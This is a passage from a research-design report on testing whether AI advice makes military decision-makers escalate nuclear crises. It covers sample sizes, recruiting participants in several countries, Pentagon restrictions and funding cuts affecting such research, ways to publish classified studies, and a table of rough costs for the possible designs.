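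A study on this scale would need 8,370 players. A smaller study, with 16 teams per arm in each of the six countries, would need only 1,440. Its combined 96 teams per arm would be enough to detect an average rise of 20 points if the effect is much the same everywhere. But the standard error of each country's estimate would be about 17 points, so the study could show that AI advice matters in general but would miss all but the largest differences between countries. The smaller study is still probably the better one to run first, because comparing the effect across countries is of little use until the effect has been shown to exist.

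### When a replication has failed

A repeat that finds no significant effect has not necessarily failed to replicate the original. Suppose AI advice raises alerts from 33 to 53 per cent, and a team in India repeats the game with 30 teams per arm. There is about a 64 per cent chance that the repeat would find no significant effect.

The rule for the three-arm game, which compares the confidence interval with a 20-point increase, can also distinguish a failed replication from an inconclusive one. The threshold should be the smallest effect that would matter, not the effect the first study found, because first results are often exaggerated.

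Before declaring a failure, researchers have to show that players received the treatment as intended. If most teams in one country didn't believe that an AI system had written the memo, the game did not test claim (a) there. Guntermann and Lenz found that researchers reported such a check for only 13 of the 139 political treatments they examined. The registration should state in advance how many players must identify the adviser correctly for a game to count. Otherwise, defenders of the claim could look for faults only in the games that went against them.

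### What a real difference would mean for the five claims

If an effect appears in some countries and not in others, the claim is too broad and its supporters need to say where it applies. The pattern can also test the explanation behind the claim. These are examples that researchers could register:

| Claim | Pattern that would support the explanation | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
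| (a) AI advice | Larger effect in countries where teams more often miss the memo's mistake | Larger effect where teams check just as carefully |
| (b) Speed | Larger effect among players used to forces that can launch within minutes | Equal or larger effect among players used to warheads in storage |
| (c) Targeting confidence | More strikes in countries where players trust their sensors more | Strikes unrelated to that trust |
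| (d) Fear for command systems | More pre-delegation where players think their command links are easier to cut | More pre-delegation where players think the links are safe |
| (e) Encounters and false blame | More retaliation where players assume that the rival's leaders ordered the act | Retaliation unrelated to that assumption |

Such patterns are weaker evidence than results from random assignment, because countries differ in many ways. With only six countries, some national trait will probably match the results by chance if researchers test enough traits. A pattern deserves more weight if researchers registered it in advance. The next step would be to vary the supposed cause within each country, for example by giving some Chinese teams forces that can launch within minutes.

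Tests of claims (c) and (d) especially need players from both sides, because one claim concerns the attacker and the other the victim. If American players became more willing to strike but Chinese players saw no threat to their command links, the danger would lie in an American first strike rather than in Chinese automation. Averaging the results across the two countries would hide this difference.

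### Reaching players in China, Russia, India and Pakistan

Public surveys are the easiest place to start. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed city-dwellers in China and Russia, and Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people in China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Nuclear taboo*, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderčo studied Russian opinion after the invasion of Ukraine and found that support for a nuclear strike on NATO had barely changed. Neither nine-country study included India or Pakistan, although the two nuclear-armed states fought each other in May 2025.

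People who think the authorities might see their answers may repeat the official position. If they do so in every arm, random assignment still allows a fair comparison, but the effect will look smaller because fewer people give answers that reflect their reactions. A country with strict censorship could therefore seem unaffected by AI advice when its respondents were hiding their views.

Researchers could recruit people closer to power through unofficial dialogues, often called Track 2, which bring together former officials, retired officers and scholars from rival countries, sometimes with serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The participants know the subject, but governments may have a say in who goes, and people who volunteer to talk to a rival are probably more cooperative than their colleagues. They may also act differently when the other side is watching. A Chinese participant,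 for example, has good reason not to order nuclear first use in front of Americans, since China's declared policy rules it out. Each side should therefore play separately, in its own language, and the organisers should release only combined results.

Dialogues also include few people. A dialogue with twenty people from one country provides four teams of five, so the full three-arm game, with 279 teams, would take about seventy dialogues. Dialogues are better suited to testing whether the scenario and its translation make sense to people who have worked on real crises.

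Retired officers are more numerous and can usually speak more freely. They know how their headquarters handled warnings and orders, which almost no civilian does. But many left before their forces adopted modern AI, so they may distrust it more than the officers now in charge, which would lead a study to underestimate the effect of AI advice. Some also depend on the government for pensions or consulting work. Serving Indian and Pakistani officers who attend staff colleges in Britain or the United States would bring more recent experience, though their governments selected them and they may adopt their hosts' way of thinking.

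Diaspora samples are the cheapest way to find native speakers, but they also have the most obvious bias, because people who leave a country often differ from those who stay. Russians who emigrated because of the war in Ukraine are unlikely to make the same choices as officers fighting it. Emigrants have also been exposed to foreign news and technology. Researchers could estimate part of this bias by giving the same short survey to emigrants and to people still living in the country.

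India and Pakistan seem the most practical places for a full wargame with experienced players, since many of their officers and officials work in English and a university in each country could host it. In China, a local university would have to recruit the players, and participants would probably be people the authorities trusted. Russia is the hardest because contact with foreign security researchers can be dangerous for Russians, so researchers would have to rely mainly on online surveys and emigrants.

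None of these groups is a good substitute for a serving general, but their biases differ. Emigrants may be more critical of their government than its serving commanders are, and retired officers may be more loyal. If AI advice led both groups to raise alert levels by a similar amount, their political views would be an unlikely explanation. If it had this effect only on emigrants, researchers would have little basis for applying the result to officers who stayed in the country.

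## Secrecy, permission and funding

An American university now needs several kinds of approval before a serving American officer can play a wargame, even for an afternoon. These officers ought to be easier to recruit than Chinese or Russian ones, since much of this research takes place in the United States. Two Pentagon offices that used to pay for outside research have also closed or shrunk.

Researchers face four separate obstacles. They may lack classified facts, such as how much warning a sensor gives. They may also lack money or permission to use serving personnel. Even a government that has supplied all three may refuse to publish a result it dislikes. Removing one obstacle often leaves the others. For example, a wargame between invented countries contains no secrets, but it still needs players and a budget.

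### The Pentagon's rules on outside events

In July 2025 the Pentagon pulled its speakers out of the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference in Colorado. Just over a week later it stopped civil servants, military officers and senior leaders from taking part in research and think-tank events, according to The Hill's *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events*. The chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the public affairs office would vet every event so that the department did not lend its name to organisations that "run counter to the values of this administration". Bertuca (2025), in *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*, called this a significant departure from previous years, including Trump's first term. Several officials quoted in *Pentagon Wants to Ban Officials from Participating in Forums Deemed Anti-Trump* (2025) did not know who would make the decisions,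 and the department was still working out its criteria.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the halt with a vetting system in a memo of 15 September 2025. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the department can refuse any organisation or person that has not shown "professionalism", but hosts do not have to share the department's views. The system applies to every event that the US government does not organise, and officials need written approval, according to Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, which summarises a Politico report. The few exemptions include some briefings for people with security clearances. The memo also favours events with broad audiences, but a research game usually has no audience because players speak more freely in private.

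The services have since adopted routine procedures to implement the memo. The Navy Department delegated approval to its components in October 2025, and the Marine Corps (2025) issued its own order on 20 November. A National Guard Bureau (2025) form requires participants to acknowledge that attending an outside event on duty implies officially representing the Guard. That requirement is a poor fit for wargames, because a player who orders a nuclear alert is not stating the Guard's position. The September framework still appears to be in force as of December 2026.

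### What the rules have done to research games

The July halt explicitly covered research events, the September rules are broad enough to include games, and some officials have reportedly been avoiding think tanks. Fewer serving officers probably now play in games at universities and think tanks, but nobody has measured the change. There is also no public count of research games that organisers cancelled, or of officers who asked to play and were refused.

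War games have continued. In July 2026, CSIS ran a tabletop exercise in which members of Congress responded to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The Pentagon's rules do not apply to members of Congress, because it does not employ them. The rules also do not cover games that the government organises, which is another reason to run an experiment within an official exercise.

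If vetting favours some hosts over others, the officers who take part in outside games may differ from those who don't, and the results might not apply to other officers.

Cuts to fellowships have also reduced contact between officers and researchers. In February 2026 Hegseth ended officer fellowships at Harvard, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and other universities from the next academic year, according to Ma (2026), in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools*. Carnegie Mellon hosts the Army's AI integration centre. NOTUS reported that the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations lost fellowships too. Officers on these fellowships could advise on a scenario or test a briefing, and researchers will now have to find that help elsewhere.

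A recent order from Pete Hegseth could help researchers, though that was probably not its purpose. On 9 November 2026 he told the colleges that educate mid-career and senior officers to introduce standardised wargames or comprehensive examinations at the end of their courses, according to *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms* (Parry, 2026). A standard game that many teams of experienced officers play every year is very close to an experimental wargame. If five colleges each had 300 students in teams of five, they would supply 300 teams in one year, enough for the three-arm game on AI advice, which needs 279. The colleges would only have to vary the source of the advice at random.

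Grades would complicate this, because students may choose whatever they expect the examiners to like. The colleges could grade a team's reasoning but not its choice of force. Publishing the results may also be difficult. Under the same order, newly hired civilian teachers will work on three-year contracts without tenure, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026). Teachers who depend on renewal may hesitate to publish evidence that a Pentagon AI system makes officers reckless.

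### Permission to study service members

An officer with permission to attend an event does not automatically have permission to be a research subject. The Pentagon's main rules on this are in Instruction 3216.02, issued in 2020. They cover studies the department supports, including by giving researchers access to personnel for recruitment, so a university can come under the rules without receiving any Pentagon money.

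The university's institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, first examines the study. A Defense Department official then checks that the board's review meets the military's additional requirements. Surveys need separate approval under Instruction 1100.13. A service can usually approve a survey of its own members, but a survey of several services needs approval at department level. Finally, a commander has to release the officers for the time the study takes. If the Pentagon sponsors a survey that includes ten or more retired officers, the White House budget office normally has to clear the questions too, because retired officers count as members of the public.

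The extra requirements exist because soldiers are used to obeying. Superiors must not pressure subordinates to take part or be present when researchers recruit them. This complicates experiments inside exercises, because a general can order officers to attend an exercise but not to volunteer for a study. The organisers could let each officer decide privately whether the researchers may use his or her data, without telling the chain of command who refused. If many refuse, the remaining officers may be more favourable to AI than those who refused, so the published results should include the refusal rate in each group.

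A command might avoid federal research rules by calling the experiment an internal evaluation, which the rules often don't cover. But the rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a registered test of whether AI advice increases escalation fits that definition almost exactly. The label would also give the command a reason to keep the results to itself.

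Researchers can get approval to study military personnel. Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment on West Point cadets, and Lin-Greenberg surveyed US officers. Both studies were short and needed no secret information. A three-hour game about nuclear alerts would probably take longer to approve, especially if it required officers from several services.

### Minerva and the Office of Net Assessment

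The Minerva Research Initiative was the Pentagon's main programme for unclassified social science at universities. Its budget was about $20 million a year, a large sum for social science (Social Science Space, 2023). A Department of Defense funding call set 28 February 2025 as the deadline for full applications. Within weeks of that date, the department announced that it was scrapping its social science portfolio to "ensure fiscal responsibility and prioritize mission-critical activities", according to a statement quoted by Free Government Information. Nicholas Evans, who held a Minerva grant and was arguing for the programme's rescue, wrote in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* (2025) that it was "now shuttered in its entirety". There is no public sign that the Pentagon has revived it.

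Much of the cancelled work concerned climate, migration or misinformation, but some was closer to the study of escalation. The Department of Defense's (2025) list of terminated awards includes about $1.66 million for a project at Old Dominion University called "Cultural Temporal Orientation of Military Officers". How officers from different cultures think about time is relevant to claim (b), that speed causes escalation.

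The three-arm game would cost about as much as that grant. If recruiting, hosting and coding cost $500 per player, the 1,395 players would cost roughly $700,000. Three staff members at $150,000 each per year for two years would add $900,000. The total of $1.6 million is about 8 per cent of what Minerva used to spend in a year.

From 1973, the Office of Net Assessment compared American and foreign military strength over the long term, often by paying outside researchers. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025). The office commissioned the Soviet interviews by Hines and colleagues, without which historians would know much less about Perimeter.

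On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). Parnell said the department would rebuild the office to match its priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. However, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), current to August 2026, still lists the director's post as abolished.

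Both accounts can be true, because the official list covers senior posts and is not comprehensive, so a smaller office under a less senior head might not appear on it. The office seems to exist in some form, with less money and less direct access to the secretary, but it is unknown whether it will again fund studies as slow as Hines's.

Private money could replace some of this, but the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy research, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. The Founders Pledge grant to CNAS for work on autonomous incidents was $100,000, which is enough for a feasibility study or a survey but not for a game with a thousand players.

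### Results nobody wants to publish

Public research money usually comes from a sponsor with an interest in the findings. Federally funded research centres can decline a sponsor's work, but recent events show that the government can also stop giving them work.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of new weapons, and by law no weapon can go into full production without that office's approval. CBS News reported that in 2025 Hegseth cut the office's civilian staff from 118 to 30 and ended all its contractor support, including the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, one of those research centres. Hegseth called much of the office's work "redundant" and "nonessential". GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office has a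 legal right to report bad news, which a research team inside an exercise would not have, yet the office has lost much of its capacity to do so. This does not show that Hegseth made the cuts to suppress bad news.

Congress could demand the results of an exercise, as it did when it asked for GAO's audit of Pentagon wargames, but officers cannot simply volunteer them. In October 2025 the Department of War (2025) centralised its dealings with Congress under its legislative affairs office and warned staff acting in an official capacity against unauthorised contact. Researchers should therefore agree the terms of publication in writing before the first game, allowing security reviewers to remove classified facts but not the findings.

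### How Britain compares

A British researcher who wants serving officers as participants faces much the same sequence of permissions as an American one. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) has its own research ethics committee, which reviews studies that the ministry runs, funds or supports, and serving personnel need authorisation to speak publicly about defence.

Politicians are more accessible. The 117 MPs who answered Schwartz and Horowitz's survey did not need the ministry's permission, and Smetana and colleagues reached both parliamentarians and government employees in policy roles. Under Britain's system, some of those MPs are or may become ministers, so they are closer to real decisions than most legislators in Washington.

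Britain's freedom of information law gives researchers a somewhat better argument for releasing an unwelcome result than American law does. When the Ministry of Defence withholds information because it could harm defence, it normally has to weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure, and the requester can complain to an independent commissioner. An American agency that has properly classified a document does not have to weigh the two. But Britain's nuclear force is small and relatively few officers have worked on its procedures, so even an anonymous result might reveal who took part, which gives the ministry another reason to refuse.

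### A study with a public half and a secret half

Governments have sometimes let outsiders study nuclear risk with classified material. In the defence authorisation act for 2020, the US Congress asked for a study of how analysts assess the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science, divided the study into two phases. The first used public information and led to the report *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The second was to use classified information.

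The 2023 report discusses the strengths and weaknesses of different methods and examines publicly known assumptions behind American strategy. It does not calculate a probability of nuclear war or recommend a single method for doing so. According to the report, formal analysis can help decision-makers by making assumptions and uncertainties explicit, but sparse data and dependence on expert judgement limit its usefulness. The experts in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops disagreed widely, which is consistent with those limits.

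Putting the public phase first lets readers check all of the public report's reasoning, because none of it relies on secret evidence. However, they can't tell whether the classified phase would have changed any of the conclusions.

### Sharing a secret study

Researchers who want to test claims about AI with classified systems have several ways to make part of their work public. The most useful is probably an unclassified twin, a second scenario that resembles the classified one but contains no secrets. It could work as follows:

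1. A team with clearances writes the classified scenario and lists the features that matter to the hypothesis, such as the warning time or the share of enemy launchers that the sensors can find.
2. The team replaces the real countries, systems and numbers with invented ones, and keeps those features roughly in proportion. If an AI tool halves the time needed to prepare a briefing in the original, it also does so in the twin.
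3. A security officer checks that nobody could work back from the invented numbers to the real ones.
4. Officers with clearances play both versions, and everyone else plays the twin.
5. The researchers compare the effect of AI in the two versions.

The last step is expensive because it requires many teams. Detecting a 20-point rise in alerts between two groups takes about 186 teams. Detecting a 20-point difference between the effect in the original and the effect in the twin takes about 740, because each effect has its own chance error and there are four groups. A small study could find only very large differences. Even if the study were large, outsiders could not confirm that the twin resembled the original, because they would never see the original. In some cases, a faithful twin may be impossible because the feature that matters is secret.

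Referees with security clearances can check some of what the public can't. A body independent of the sponsor, such as a scientific academy, would choose three or four experts, and the sponsor would give them the plan, the raw data and the computer code. They would publish signed answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the analysis followed the plan, whether anyone removed teams, and whether the public summary matches the data. GAO already does something similar for Congress. Readers would still have to trust the referees, who would have to trust that the sponsor had shown them everything. The government also decides who keeps a clearance, which could make a referee cautious.

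The simplest arrangement is a public summary with a secret annex. The summary should list every outcome the researchers registered and either give its result or mark it as withheld. If it gave only the "main findings", readers would not know that any results were missing. If it listed five registered outcomes and gave results for three, they would know that two were withheld, though not whether those two contradicted the others.

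The researchers could also agree with the sponsor to delay release. Before the game, the sponsor would set a publication date, deposit a copy of the data with an archive, and name an official who must justify any extension in writing. Since declassification often takes decades, a promise to publish within five years would be a large improvement. Until then the public could not verify any of the results, and the sponsor could still break the promise. Delay also does more harm in AI research than in history, because the AI systems in a 2026 exercise would be obsolete by 2031 and the results might no longer help anyone decide which system to buy.

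League and Dawson point out that using locally stored models eases the security problem in language model studies, because running a classified scenario on a company's servers raises difficult questions about accreditation and data handling. They believe wargaming institutions, universities, AI developers and the national laboratories will need to cooperate, since few institutions have all of the necessary computing power, classified access and senior leaders.

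### A plan sealed by its fingerprint

Ordinary pre-registration requires a public plan, which a classified study can't have. But researchers can keep their plan secret when they write it and still prove later that it predates the study. They do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to write a second file with the same one.

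The procedure has six steps:

1. The team writes the full plan, including the hypotheses, main outcome, number of teams and analysis.
2. It adds a long random string to the end. Without this, someone who guessed the wording of a short plan could confirm the guess by calculating its fingerprint.
3. It calculates the fingerprint and has a security officer approve its release.
4. It posts the fingerprint in a public registry, which records the date.
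5. It runs the study and stores the plan unchanged.
6. When the plan is declassified, the team releases it with the random string. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and see whether it matches.

If a censor deletes even one line of the plan before release, the plan will no longer match its published fingerprint. The team can avoid this by dividing the plan into sections, giving each its own random string and fingerprint, and listing those fingerprints in a file. It then publishes only the file's fingerprint. Later it can release the hypotheses, their random string and the list while keeping the scenario secret. Readers can use the random string to check the hypotheses against an entry on the list, then check the list against the published fingerprint. A careful team would also publish fingerprints from two unrelated hash functions, in case someone finds a weakness in one.

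A matching fingerprint shows only that the plan existed on the recorded date. It doesn't show that the data are genuine or that the team hadn't already seen them, although prior access is less of a concern if the exercise has a public start date. The most serious gap is that a team could seal many plans and open only the one that succeeded. Sealing sixteen plans, each naming a different outcome, would protect readers no better than testing sixteen outcomes with no registration. The registry should therefore give each study one number and accept only one main plan under it. If the government never releases the plan, the public can't check it against the fingerprint, though cleared referees still could.

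### What could start now

The table compares the designs using rough estimates of cost and time. The language-model estimate assumes 400 games, each with 40 calls to the model, and 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call. These 160 million tokens would cost $800 at $5 per million, so most of the expense would be salaries. The estimate for the human wargame is based on the three-arm design, and the one for several countries assumes the smaller version with 1,440 players.

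| Design | Access needed | Likely cost and time | Main obstacle | What could start now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Ethics approval; more permissions for serving personnel | $20,000 to $100,000; 3 to 9 months | Permission, if the respondents are officers | A registered survey of the public and of legislators comparing AI and human advice |
| Games played by language models | Public or locally stored models | Under $100,000, mostly salaries; 2 to 6 months | Secrecy about the systems governments use | The two-by-two test of goals and menus |
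| Experimental wargame with people | Retired officers, officials and students | About $1.6 million; 2 to 3 years | Money | Pilot games, a codebook and a registered plan |
| Experiment inside a government exercise | A host command, serving officers and clearances | Perhaps $200,000 per exercise; several years to reach enough teams | Permission, then publication | A proposal to add random assignment to the service colleges' new wargames |
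| Archival study | Released files | $50,000 to $200,000; 1 to 2 years | Secrecy, since many records are closed | Coding the American false alarms and the accounts of Perimeter |
| Register of encounters | Public reports at first, naval logs later | $100,000 to $300,000 a year, for many years | Governments leave out encounters that embarrass them | An open-source register with fixed coding rules |
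| Replication in several countries | Partner universities and local approvals | $1.5 million to $3 million; 3 years or more | Access to participants in China and Russia | Translation and pilot games in India and Pakistan |
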